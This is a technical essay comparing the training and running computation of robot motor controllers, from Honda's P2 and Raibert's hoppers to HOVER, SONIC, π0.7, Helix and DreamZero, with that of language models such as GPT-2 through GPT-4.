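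Honda's humanoids also depended on good mechanics. The company began work on walking in 1986. According to Honda's *History of Robotics Development*, P1, its first model with a torso and arms, still relied on an external computer and power supply. P2, unveiled in 1996, carried both on board. IEEE Milestones Wiki's *Honda's P2, First Bipedal Robot, 1996*, a draft nomination for an engineering award, reports that P2's mechanism was so precise that it could walk on flat floors by following planned joint movements, without using its sensors to correct them.

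P2 did need corrections on rougher ground, but the principle behind them was simple. *The Honda humanoid robot* describes how P2 compared the point where the ground should push on it if it were moving as planned with the point where the ground was actually pushing. The distance between these points, multiplied by the vertical force, gives the tipping moment, which is how strongly the robot is being turned over. To counter the tipping, P2 could change how its feet pressed on the ground, speed up its body in the direction of the fall, or change where it took its next step. It used a commercially available computer board. A person still had to choose the destination by clicking on a screen, and P2 could not get up after a fall.

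In 1992 Raibert founded Boston Dynamics, which introduced its humanoid Atlas in 2013. Atlas did a backflip in 2017 and later ran obstacle courses. Its engineers largely designed this behaviour by hand. They wrote equations for the robot's physics and prepared many movements in advance. Onboard computers then adjusted the forces as the robot moved. Atlas needed far more computing than a hopper, but it didn't need a large training run.

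In 2018 OpenAI trained a neural network in simulation to turn a block in the fingers of a humanlike robot hand until a chosen face was showing. In 2019 it trained another to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with one hand, while an ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. The hand solved the hardest scrambles in about 20% of attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI training, estimates that training took 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the block and 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the cube.

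### Language machines

Around 1970 Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, an early language program that discussed a simulated table of blocks with its user in typed English. It could work out what the word "it" referred to, follow instructions, and explain why it had moved something. SHRDLU ran on a PDP-6, the slower predecessor of the PDP-10. Winograd had written the program's grammar and knowledge of blocks by hand, and nobody managed to extend the approach to general conversation.

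Machine translation researchers had met the same difficulty earlier. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English using 250 words and six grammar rules. It ran on an IBM 701, which did about 16,000 additions a second. The organisers hoped to solve translation within a few years, but in 1966 a US government panel concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Companies kept selling rule-based systems for decades, but people had to write more rules and exceptions for every new subject.

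In the late 1980s IBM researchers replaced the rules with statistics from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of:

P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability that someone would write e in English, which keeps the translation fluent, and P(f | e) is the probability that f is the French version of e, which keeps it faithful. A program that estimates P(e) is a language model, like the GPT models, though IBM's worked by counting how often short sequences of words occurred.

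By 2007 Google had counted short word sequences in nearly two trillion words of web text for its translation system. That is far more text than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, yet no table of counts could write a sensible page. GPT-2 did much more arithmetic on each word. It has 1.5 billion parameters, so by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter, each training token took about 9 billion FLOP, whereas adding a word to a table takes a handful of operations. With the methods people knew, fluent language therefore took a great deal of computation per word as well as a large amount of text.

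Epoch AI's estimates put the later language models and the robot hand on the same scale:

| Year | System | Training compute (FLOP) | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI's hand, block | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | Turn a block to show a chosen face |
| 2019 | OpenAI's hand, Rubik's cube | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | Solve the cube, unreliably |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | Write fluent paragraphs that soon lost the thread |
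| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Attempt a new task after seeing a few examples |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Hold a conversation as the first ChatGPT |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Pass many professional exams |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's estimate for a half-sized version of GPT-2 is higher than its estimate for the full-sized one, so the GPT-2 figure could be wrong by several times. That error is small compared with the 11,000-fold rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The estimate for language depends more on which of the four models counts as the first with fluent general language. GPT-2's sentences were usually grammatical, but ordinary people started using these systems in large numbers only with ChatGPT.

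### How fair is the comparison?

The histories don't clearly show that movement takes less computation than language, because much of the gap is between systems that engineers designed and systems that learned, whether they handled words or objects. A VAX running without a break from 1981 to 1989 would have carried out about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions. Even if the Leg Laboratory had used all of them to find its controllers, training GPT-2 would still have taken several million times as much computation. But the Rubik's cube hand, a movement system that learned, also took millions of times as much.

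A count of training FLOP leaves out the engineers' thinking. Moravec (1998) writes in *ROBOT* that a group of thirty engineers developed Honda's P2 over a decade. If all thirty worked on it throughout, that is about two billion seconds of working time. At Erdil's estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a brain, their brains performed between 2 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about the range from GPT-3's training compute to GPT-4's. This is not a serious measure of the computation needed to achieve walking, since most of a brain's activity has nothing to do with the task at hand, and the GPT figures leave out the thinking of OpenAI's researchers. But it shows why the fact that Honda needed no training compute is a poor argument that walking is easy to learn.

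A robot's mechanical design can also reduce the computation it needs, an advantage that language models don't have. Raibert's hopper had a spring that returned energy from one bounce to the next. The Japanese engineer Shigeo Hirose designed a leg whose linkage turned each motor's motion into a straight movement of the foot, so its computer could skip a calculation that other walking machines had to do. Such designs help much more with a repeated stride than with picking up whatever is on a table.

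Robots have progressed further in walking than in handling objects. In 1961, two decades before Raibert's first hopper, Heinrich Ernst's computer-controlled arm at MIT was stacking blocks. Yet Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argues that no humanlike robot hand has since shown much general dexterity. The most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks's own company later put a camera in such a gripper so that it could steer towards an object, which he says would have needed too much computing for a reasonably priced product in the 1970s. Slow computers were therefore an obstacle to handling objects, but the task remained difficult after computers became faster.

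Some language tasks also need little computation. In 1971 Ralph Gorin wrote a spelling corrector for the PDP-10 at Stanford's AI laboratory, where Moravec soon found the same type of computer far too slow for vision. For each unknown word, Gorin's program searched its word list for entries that differed by one letter or by two swapped adjacent letters. Like Raibert's landing rule, it did one well-defined job with a few simple operations. Anyone who compared only spelling correction with the Stanford Cart would conclude that language needs almost no computation and movement needs a lot.

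Differences in funding also distort the record. Moravec notes that weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers through the decades when robots ran on about 1 MIPS, so the Cart's five hours partly reflect what a robotics laboratory could afford. After 2018 the largest sums went to training language models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. By 2023 nobody had spent close to that much on training a robot hand from scratch, and the small training runs used for robots could not show that small runs were enough.

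Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, draws the opposite conclusion from the order of events. He takes the arrival of ChatGPT before home robots as support for Moravec's paradox, and suspects that the subtlest movements take "drastically more computation and insight". Language did come first if the standard is broad usefulness, but he gives no figure for the computation. He also notes that researchers cannot scrape robot data from the web as they can text. A lack of data would have delayed home robots even if movement needed very little computing.

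### What would a like-for-like threshold be?

A fair comparison would use movement and language skills that are similarly broad and that the machine acquired in the same way. For narrow skills that engineers programmed by hand, movement and language needed about the same amount of computing. Programs for hopping across a floor, correcting spelling and discussing toy blocks all ran on computers of around 1 MIPS or less.

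Among narrow skills that a network learned, language took less computation than handling objects. Eldan and Li trained models with under 10 million parameters that could write simple children's stories. Training a model of that size on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, thousands of times less than OpenAI used to train a robot hand to turn a block. This comparison understates the computation behind the language skill, because the training stories came from much larger models that took a lot of computation to train. The robot hand also had to learn by trial and error in many varied simulations so that its skill would transfer to a real hand. Still, it is hard to find a pair of narrow learned skills from these years in which handling objects clearly took less computation than language.

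Language models became capable of general conversation somewhere between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation, depending on the standard. The physical equivalent would be a general-purpose robot. None existed in 2023, so we can't tell from the history up to then whether training one would have taken more or less computation than GPT-4.

The threshold also depends on how many mistakes people will accept. ChatGPT gained a huge following while it was still inventing facts, because users can ignore a bad answer. Buyers were much less tolerant of the mobile robots that companies tried to sell in the 1980s and 1990s. Moravec reports that customers wanted six months between errors, and sent back machines that had worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, ran over an employee's foot or fell down the stairs. Raibert's biped landed seven somersaults out of ten, which was a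 success for an experiment but far below that standard. If we count walking as achieved in the 1980s, we are therefore judging robots by their demonstrations, whereas language is usually dated to the year it became a popular product.

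## Why can a small neural network keep a humanoid robot on its feet?

A humanoid robot stays upright through feedback control, which means measuring an error and correcting it many times a second. Balancing a broom on an open palm works the same way. When the broom leans, gravity pulls it further over, so the person moves their palm in the same direction to bring it back under the broom's weight. They don't have to calculate exactly how far to move, because a moment later they can see how much of the lean is left and correct again.

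For a machine, an engineer could write the rule as:

correction = a × lean + b × speed of lean

The engineer tunes the constants a and b. The first term makes the correction stronger the further the broom has tipped. The second term depends on how fast the broom is tipping, and without it the broom would keep swinging back and forth past upright.

Tall objects topple slowly, which gives a controller time to correct a lean. If a humanoid's weight is centred 0.9 metres above the floor, a small lean takes about 0.3 seconds to grow to 2.7 times its size. A controller that acts 50 times a second makes a correction every 0.02 seconds, and the lean grows by only about 7% in that time. A slightly wrong correction therefore does little harm, because the next one comes before the error has grown much.

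Each robot joint uses a similar rule. In *SENTINEL* (2025), a paper on a humanoid that follows written instructions, a network outputs a target angle for each of 29 joints 50 times a second. A simpler controller then sets each motor's torque, or turning force, 200 times a second, from the gap between the joint's target and measured angles and from the joint's speed. A stationary knee 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from its target gets 30 newton-metres of torque under the constants in *HWC-Loco* (2025), which describes a walking controller for a 47-kilogram humanoid. The rule takes four arithmetic operations per joint per update. Even at 1,000 updates a second, the rate in *ExtremControl* (2026), 29 joints need only about 116,000 FLOP/s.

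The joint rule moves a leg to its target, but something else has to choose the target. A foot can push on the floor but cannot pull on it, so a robot that leans too far has to take a step. Before it can lift one foot, it must shift its weight onto the other, so the controller has to look ahead.

A model predictive controller measures the robot's position and speed, then uses equations for the robot's physics to predict how the body would move over the next second or so under different forces. It picks the forces that give the best predicted result, applies only the first small part of that plan, then measures again and replans. This constant replanning is also a form of feedback control, so the predictions don't have to be perfect.

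The robot has to do all this planning while it is moving, which makes the problem hard. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* explains that a leg's physics are different when it swings and when it is planted, and that switching between the two makes planning require a lot of computation. If a plan has ten stages and each of the two feet can be on or off the floor at each stage, there are 4¹⁰ possible patterns of contact, or about a million. Engineers usually simplify the problem, for example by assuming that both feet stay planted while the hands work. A robot that plans this way can't take a quick step to recover if somebody bumps into it.

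### Practising in simulation

A learned controller avoids most of this calculation at run time because the search for good movements happens during training. The usual method is reinforcement learning. A network starts with random parameters and controls a robot badly. A program scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make actions that scored better than expected more likely.

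Real robots are poorly suited to learning by trial and error. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a real four-legged robot, Minitaur, to walk. They warned that long trial and error can damage legged robots, so they designed a method that needed few attempts. Most researchers instead used simulators, where it is easy to run many attempts.

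*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) made simulated training much faster by running both the physics simulation and the training on one graphics processor, which could simulate thousands of robots at once. Earlier systems usually simulated the physics on ordinary processors and trained the network on a graphics processor, and copying data between them could take far longer than the graphics processor's own calculations.

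In each cycle of their training, 4,096 simulated robots took 24 control steps, or about half a second of walking, which produced 98,304 examples of an action and its result. The program used these to update the network that all the robots shared, and the robots carried on from where they were. Training on rough ground took 1,500 cycles, or 147 million control steps in total, equal to 34 days of continuous practice by one robot. This took less than 20 minutes, compared with 12 to 120 hours for previous methods. Training on flat ground took under four minutes.

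The score had nine parts. The robots gained points mainly for moving at the speed and in the direction the program commanded, and lost points for jerky commands, bouncing, high torque and collisions. Early versions of the score produced odd gaits, such as walking with one leg dragging, and the researchers had to adjust how much each part counted.

The program also matched the terrain's difficulty to each robot's progress. A robot that crossed its square of terrain moved on to harder ground, while one that covered less than half the expected distance went back to easier ground. Steps rose from 5 centimetres on the easiest terrain to 20 on the hardest.

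A network can learn behaviour that works only in the simulator, because simulated physics never matches the real world exactly. To prevent this, Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a different amount of friction with the ground, added errors to its sensor readings, and shoved it every ten seconds. Engineers call this domain randomisation. A network that works across the whole range of simulated conditions will probably work on the real robot too, if the real conditions fall within that range.

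The researchers then copied the network, without changing its parameters, to a real four-legged robot called ANYmal. The robot walked up and down stairs, but its laser-based map of the ground was less accurate than the simulated one, so the researchers limited its speed to 0.6 metres a second. They also trained a two-legged robot, Cassie, on the same terrain, but only in simulation.

Humanoids have since caught up. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) used a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, to train a humanoid to walk on rough ground while being pushed. That card performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at standard precision, so 15 minutes of training probably took less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training a 10-million-parameter model to write children's stories takes about as much. Balance and gait can therefore take little compute to learn as well as to run, at least if one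 leaves out the experiments that led to the final successful run.

### Two controllers of about a million parameters

HOVER is a single network designed to follow many kinds of command. Some earlier controllers accepted a walking speed, others an angle for every joint, and others positions for the head and hands. HOVER accepts more than 15 combinations of such commands.

Training had two stages. In the first, the developers adapted a large collection of human motion-capture recordings to the robot's proportions and used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" network to imitate them in simulation. The reward used to train the teacher had two dozen parts. The teacher received information that a real robot can't easily measure, including the position and speed of every part of its body.

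The second stage produced HOVER, the "student". It received only what the real robot's sensors could supply, such as joint angles and the direction of gravity, for the last 25 steps. The program also hid random parts of the command, so the student had to learn to move the whole body sensibly when it received, for example, only a position for the head. The student controlled the simulated robot while the teacher calculated the action it would have taken in the same situation, and training brought the student's outputs closer to the teacher's.

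This second stage matters a great deal. *OmniH2O* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method used for HOVER's predecessor. In simulation, a controller trained with the same 25-step history but by reinforcement learning alone followed only 47% of the test motions, compared with 94% for one trained with a teacher.

*HOVER* reports that, in simulation, its controller stayed up in about 99% of motions and beat each of four earlier kinds of specialist controller on at least 7 of 12 measures. The developers also tested it on a real humanoid 1.8 metres tall. They measured how well it followed 20 motions while standing, and it beat the specialists on 11 of 12 measures. They also had the robot walk while they abruptly changed the type of command, but they did not score those trials, so the real-world measurements cover standing much better than walking.

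HOVER's running compute of about 150 million FLOP/s is calculated from two figures that are not in its paper. Jim Fan, one of the project's leaders, gave the parameter count of 1.5 million, according to OODA Loop's *Researchers Propose Neural Whole-Body Controller for Humanoid Robots* (2024). The rate of 50 steps a second comes from HOVER's predecessor, which He and colleagues ran on the same model of robot.

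HOVER's parameter count is plausible because it accepts more kinds of command than its predecessor, which had about 1.02 million parameters (1,665 inputs, three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and 19 outputs).

More than 80% of the predecessor's parameters are in the first layer, which mostly reads the 25-step history. Without the history, the same design would have only about 213,000 parameters. In simulation, He and colleagues found that a version without the history followed 93.8% of motions, compared with 94.1% for the full version. They kept the history because it lets the network infer how fast the robot is moving, which the joint sensors do not measure directly.

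Agility Robotics uses an even smaller network for its humanoid, Digit. It has under one million parameters and a short-term memory that carries information from one time step to the next. The company trained it on decades of simulated time in three or four days, then ran it on the real robot with no further training.

Agility mostly wants Digit to carry things, so Digit's training differed from HOVER's. Recordings of people rarely include the far edges of a robot's reach, so the company generated random targets for the hands and torso everywhere Digit can reach. The network moves the hands to the targets and makes the robot step when necessary. Agility says Digit can lift very heavy objects this way, but it gives no success rates. In a demonstration where Digit shopped for groceries, separate software recognised the objects and selected the next action.

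### Why so little computation is enough

These networks can be small partly because they produce few outputs. At each step, HOVER outputs 19 numbers, one target angle per joint, while GPT-2 scores 50,257 possible tokens. In the largest GPT-2, the table used for that scoring has about 80 million parameters, over 50 times as many as all of HOVER. But the number of outputs can't be the main reason, since OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand has only about twenty motors and still took months to train.

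Constant correction matters more. When Luo and colleagues tested their SONIC controller on a real humanoid, its feet were on average 54 millimetres from their intended positions relative to the body, nearly twice the error in simulation. The robot still completed 123 of 124 motions, because its sensors measured the result of each error and the network could respond again 20 milliseconds later. A language model also receives its own output as input, but nothing in the text corrects a wrong date, and later sentences may build on the mistake. Newer models often check their work, but this takes more tokens.

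The robot's body also helps it balance. The joint rule makes each joint behave like a spring with a shock absorber, and *ExtremControl* uses settings meant to bring a joint back to its target without overshooting. If a foot lands early on a bump, the leg can give a little before the network produces its next command. Today's humanoids rely on their mechanics much less than McGeer's motorless walkers did, because motors drive every joint. Still, a language model has no similar mechanism to improve a sentence between one token and the next.

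Efficient simulation mainly reduces the computation needed for training. A robot walking on hard ground is a set of rigid parts that touches the floor in a few places, and the physics is well understood. *ExtremControl* simulated 8,192 humanoids on one graphics processor at more than 100,000 control steps a second, which gives over half an hour of practice every second. The simulation is not exact, but randomising its conditions during training makes up for much of the difference from a real robot. He and colleagues varied the weight of each body part by up to 30% and delayed commands by 20 to 60 milliseconds.

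Language has no comparable simulator. A program can easily detect that a robot has fallen, but it can't use a formula to tell whether an explanation is clear, so developers need human writing or human judgments. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a computer can check a proof or run code. Simulating movement also gets harder as the number of contacts grows. Rudin and colleagues saved time by checking for collisions only at the feet, shins, knees and main body, a shortcut that wouldn't work for a robot that has to grasp things.

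The main reason for the difference in size is probably that a balance controller, like Eldan and Li's story models, has few facts to store. Gravity is the same everywhere, and the robot's body stays nearly the same from day to day. The command supplies the movement. SONIC, for example, receives ten future poses covering about a second, so it can follow a dance without storing the whole dance in its parameters. If HOVER is small because it has little to store, a network that handles a wider range of physical tasks should need to be larger.

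### What larger networks add

SONIC tests that prediction. Luo and colleagues argue that humanoid controllers stayed small because researchers trained them on narrow tasks with hand-designed scores, where extra computation could improve little. They instead trained a controller on the broader task of following almost any human movement, using about 700 hours of recordings that included walking, dancing, fighting and using tools. The score compared the robot's pose with the recorded one at every step, so they didn't need to design a separate score for each skill.

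They then varied the size of the network and the amounts of data and computation. A GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

| What they varied | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 1.2 million parameters | 42 million parameters |
| Recorded motion | 4 million frames | 100 million frames |
| Training | about 2,000 GPU hours | about 21,000 GPU hours |

All three increases improved results in simulation. The main test used 7,016 recordings of kinds of movement absent from training, such as particular dance moves. An attempt failed if the height of the robot's body, hands or feet was ever more than 25 centimetres off. The smallest network succeeded on 98.0% of these motions and the largest on 99.6%. The average error in the position of body parts fell from 27.7 to 23.8 millimetres.

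Using 35 times as many parameters cut failures from 20 in every thousand motions to 4, an important improvement for a machine that could fall on somebody. But the smallest network, which is smaller than HOVER, could already follow nearly all the unfamiliar movements. The result is therefore stronger evidence that larger networks improve reliability than that small ones cannot control a humanoid. Even the largest network needs only about 4 billion FLOP/s to run, a small fraction of what a large chatbot uses.

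SONIC matters more to the claim that learning to move takes little computation. Each of its 128 graphics processors simulated 4,096 robots for 24 steps per cycle over 50,000 cycles, for a total of about 630 billion steps, or 400 years of practice. The training procedure used each step five times, so by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per use, the 42-million-parameter network took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. This excludes the physics simulation and a second network that helped with training. The total is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the Rubik's cube hand, nearly half its estimate for GPT-2, and thousands of times more than a humanoid needed to learn only to walk. Luo and colleagues were not trying to minimize computation, so a careful developer could probably get similar results with less.

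Luo and colleagues also used more computation to train OpenHomie, a controller designed mainly for walking at a commanded speed. It performed best when trained on 8 graphics processors, surviving 95.0% of simulated trials at up to 2 metres a second. With 32 processors, it survived 91.2% and followed the commanded speed less accurately. They suggest that a network gains little from further training once it has mastered a narrow task, but can keep learning from varied motion. This fits the idea that ordinary walking needs little computation and that a wider range of movements needs more.

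SONIC also beat OpenHomie at walking and running at commanded speeds of up to 5 metres a second, surviving 98.5% of trials to OpenHomie's 43.0%. Most of the difference came from high speeds, where OpenHomie usually fell, so the comparison is partly between a controller trained on running and one that wasn't. Still, it shows that training on many kinds of movement doesn't have to make a network worse at a basic skill.

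SONIC has no camera input, and Luo and colleagues removed recordings of stair climbing and sitting from its training data because the robot could not perform those motions. It also failed on some unfamiliar motions, including a zombie-style crawl and sitting cross-legged. The crawl exceeded the robot's joint limits. Both motions also involve long or complicated contact with the ground, which Luo and colleagues say is still difficult for the controller.

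## Does the saving last when a robot must see and handle objects?

The saving mostly disappears once a robot has to interpret camera images. Controllers like HOVER and SONIC receive a movement to follow and don't process camera images. A robot that puts away groceries has to find the jar, choose how to grip it and notice if it slips, and the networks that currently do this have billions of parameters instead of millions. Most of the extra computation goes into understanding the scene, while producing the movements takes a fairly small share.

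### Why objects are harder than floors

A walking robot touches the ground in a few places, and the ground is usually firm. Gripping depends more delicately on details that a robot can't easily measure. Suppose a robot holds a glass between two fingers, so that only friction keeps it from falling. Each finger has to squeeze with a force of at least:

force = weight / (2 × μ)

Here μ measures how well the surfaces grip each other. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger must squeeze with 3 newtons, but if the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each must squeeze with 7.5. It is hard for a robot to see whether a glass is wet, and if it always squeezed hard, it would crush paper cups. Floors can be slippery too, but a robot can often recover from a sliding foot by taking another step, while a dropped glass breaks.

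Friction is also hard to simulate accurately. The blogger ameliakmichael notes that laboratories usually have to add real-world data when they train robots in simulation to handle delicate objects. Objects that bend are another problem. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a 2026 review of robot abilities for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain point out that a flexible cable can twist and sag while a robot tries to plug it in.

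Handling objects doesn't always require a sense of touch, though. Robots from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, inserted a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras. The creator of these test chores had expected both to need force sensors, he told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Figure added sensors instead. It reports that its newer robot has fingertips that detect a force of three grams, and cameras in its palms for when the fingers hide an object from the head camera.

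Variety in tasks and surroundings probably adds more to the computation than gripping does. According to Rivière and Denain, warehouse robots already pick up thousands of types of object reliably because the task is simple and companies can design the surroundings around the robot. Purpose-built systems work well in those conditions, but a home keeps changing, and a robot there should be able to handle new objects, such as pans, without being retrained.

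The robot also has to know what it is looking at. Figure's *Helix*, the announcement of the company's 2025 robot model, describes a robot that picked up a toy cactus when asked for the "desert item". That takes the kind of general knowledge that makes language models large.

### How a VLA turns images into movement

A VLA gets this knowledge from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, mostly from the web. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA from Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters.

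The robot's cameras supply up to four images: one from the front, one from each wrist and sometimes one from the rear. A vision network of 400 million parameters converts each image into tokens, so that the rest of the model can process images and words together. The model can also use up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken a second apart. The vision network compresses these, so they add no tokens.

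The text is more detailed than an ordinary command. In one example, the task is to peel vegetables and the immediate step is to pick up the peeler. The text also specifies a speed, the highest quality score and no mistakes. The developers trained the model on clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones, labeled for speed and quality, so it learned what a high-scoring attempt looks like. The model also receives the robot's joint positions.

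A network of 4 billion parameters, which includes the vision network, processes all of this. Another network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", uses the results to produce 50 movements, enough for one second on a robot that takes 50 commands a second.

The action expert starts with random numbers and improves them in five rounds, using a method called flow matching. During training, the developers mix a recorded movement with random noise:

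mixture = t × movement + (1 − t) × noise

Here t varies between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the movement minus the noise, the direction from the noise to the movement. On the robot, each round adds a fifth of the predicted difference to the current numbers. The method is useful because there is often more than one good way to move. A hand can pass a vase on the left or the right, but a network that learned the average of the two would steer the hand into the vase and knock it over.

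The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 movements in each set before switching to the next, so at 50 commands a second it replans two or three times a second. A simple joint controller, like the one in a walking robot, turns each target into motor force. Calculating a new set takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, and the arm keeps moving in the meantime. During training, the developers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, which taught the model to continue smoothly from movements already under way.

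Most of the computation goes into interpreting the scene and instruction. If the input is 300 tokens long, the 4-billion-parameter network uses about 2.4 trillion FLOP to process it. The action expert, which generates the movements, processes 50 tokens in each of five rounds, which takes about 0.43 trillion FLOP. Interpretation thus takes more than five times as much computation as generating the movements, and would take about 15 times as much with 800 tokens, the number π0 uses. These figures only roughly separate the two tasks, because the larger network may also work out things like where to grip.

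### A slow network above a fast one

Figure describes a trade-off between vision-language models, which are general but slow, and small movement networks, which are fast but narrow. Its original Helix combined a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, which ran seven to nine times a second, and a movement network with 80 million parameters, which ran 200 times a second.

The slow network reduces the scene and the instruction to a list of numbers, which it stores in shared memory. The fast network combines the latest list with fresh camera images to control the robot's wrists, fingers, torso and head. Figure trained the two networks together, so no engineer had to decide what the numbers mean. The list is always slightly out of date, and Figure reproduced that delay in training. Each network ran on its own low-power processor inside the robot.

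Helix 02, the 2026 successor, added a 10-million-parameter balance network beneath these two. Figure reports that this network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The middle network now also controls the legs. The robot can unscrew a bottle cap, pick a single pill out of an organiser and push exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. A later version, Helix 2.5, uses one pretrained model as the basis for tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, according to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026).

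A small network can need a lot of computation if it has to process images 200 times a second, as the fast network in the original Helix does. If Helix's slow network processes 300 tokens eight times a second, it needs about 34 trillion FLOP/s. The fast network has about a ninetieth of the parameters but runs 25 times as often. It would need nearly 10 trillion FLOP/s if it also processed 300 tokens each time, or about 1 trillion with 30 tokens. The balance network in Helix 02 processes no images and needs only about 20 billion FLOP/s.

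### Predicting video to choose a movement

Still images and captions can teach a network what a shoelace is, but they contain little about how to untie one. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, therefore started from a network that generates video. Their system, Nvidia's DreamZero, is a world action model. It predicts what the robot's cameras will show next, together with the movements that would make it happen. The paper splits this prediction into two parts:

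P(video, movements) = P(video | past, instruction) × P(movements | past, video)

P(video | past, instruction) is the probability of a particular future, given what the robot has seen and been asked to do. P(movements | past, video) is the probability of particular movements, given what the robot has seen and that future. DreamZero handles both with a single 14-billion-parameter network. After each set of movements, the software replaces the predicted frames with real ones from the cameras, so errors in the video don't accumulate.

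Ye and colleagues found that most failures began with a mistake in the predicted video, which the robot's movements then matched. A larger video network predicted and acted better. In their tests on unfamiliar tasks, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the best VLA they tried.

This ability takes a lot of computation. DreamZero also starts from noise, and it originally refined the video and movements in 16 rounds. Each round required two passes through the network, one with the instruction and one without, because comparing the two results makes the output follow the instruction more closely. On one processor, calculating 1.6 seconds of movement took 5.7 seconds.

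The researchers cut this to 150 milliseconds, or about seven updates a second. They split the two passes between two Nvidia GB200 processors and stored numbers at lower precision. They cut the 16 rounds to four by reusing the previous round's result whenever it was hardly changing. They then retrained the network to choose movements while the predicted video was still mostly noise, which cut the four rounds to one with little loss of performance. The robot apparently doesn't need a finished video, so the task requires much less computation than the original system used.

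Other video-based systems are less ready for use. *Action Images* (2026) presents a world action model that represents an arm's commands as pictures within the video. The model does not yet work as a closed-loop policy, which keeps correcting its movements using new camera images. Its developers plan to train a faster version.

π0.7 can use a more limited form of prediction. A separate 14-billion-parameter model draws the scene as it should look after the next step, such as a fridge with its door open. Ai and colleagues report that this takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 processors, and the system refreshes the pictures at least every four seconds. The model processes nearly 10,000 tokens in 25 rounds. If every token passed through 7 billion parameters in every round, the average would be about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, far more than π0.7 itself needs. The real figure is probably lower, because some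 of the work need not be repeated in each round.

### What each system costs to run

The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token gives a rough running cost for each type of system:

| System | Active parameters | Tokens per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance controller | 1 million | 1 | 50 | 10⁸ |
| VLA | 5 billion | 300 | 5 | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| DreamZero | 14 billion | 5,000 (two passes of 2,500) | 7 | 10¹⁵ |
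| Language model | 100 billion | 1 | 50 | 10¹³ |

The balance controller uses about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as the language model, the VLA one and a half times as much, and DreamZero about a hundred times as much. The large saving is therefore limited to the fast bottom layer, and a robot that sees and plans can need as much computation to run as a chatbot. This counts against the claim that all motor control takes less computation to run than language, although most of a VLA's computation goes into interpreting the scene.

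The estimate for the VLA depends heavily on the number of tokens. Chiam and colleagues estimate the input at tens to a few hundred tokens per camera frame, and most of these robots have several cameras. With π0's 800 tokens, the total would be 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. But a VLA that replanned only two or three times a second, as π0.7 does, would need about half the computation shown in the table.

DreamZero's figure is the least certain. Chiam and colleagues say only that each pass involves thousands of tokens, so 2,500 tokens is a guess, and the total could be several times too high or too low. Running DreamZero just once for every 1.6 seconds of movement would take about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, still nine times the language model's figure, but the robot would react more slowly.

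The language model's figure covers writing for one person and excludes the computation needed to read a long prompt. But a robot's model has to run for as long as the robot works, while a chatbot stops when it finishes its answer. Over an eight-hour day, the VLA in the table would use as much computation as the language model would use to write about 2.2 million tokens.

### Deadlines, batteries and chips

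A chatbot developer can train a model and then find enough processors to run it. Chiam and colleagues argue that robot developers have to choose affordable hardware first and then design a model to fit it. They say that most leading robot models have between 5 and 14 billion parameters, whereas the largest language models have trillions.

One reason is that the robot stops mid-movement if DreamZero hasn't calculated the next set of movements by the time the current 1.6 seconds run out. Chiam and colleagues ran DreamZero on a B300, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, and found that the processor could supply at most seven robots in time, so each calculation took no more than about 0.23 seconds. Jetson Thor, Nvidia's best chip for robots, has about a fourteenth of a B300's computing power, so it would need around three seconds to calculate 1.6 seconds of movement. Chiam and colleagues ran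 a single round without the retraining that Nvidia used, and didn't check how well a robot would perform.

A robot that moves more slowly can sometimes use slower computation, because its hand travels less far between corrections. Rivière and Denain think a household robot could take five times as long as a person and still be just as useful if its owner is out. Moving slowly helps less when the object itself is moving, such as a slipping glass.

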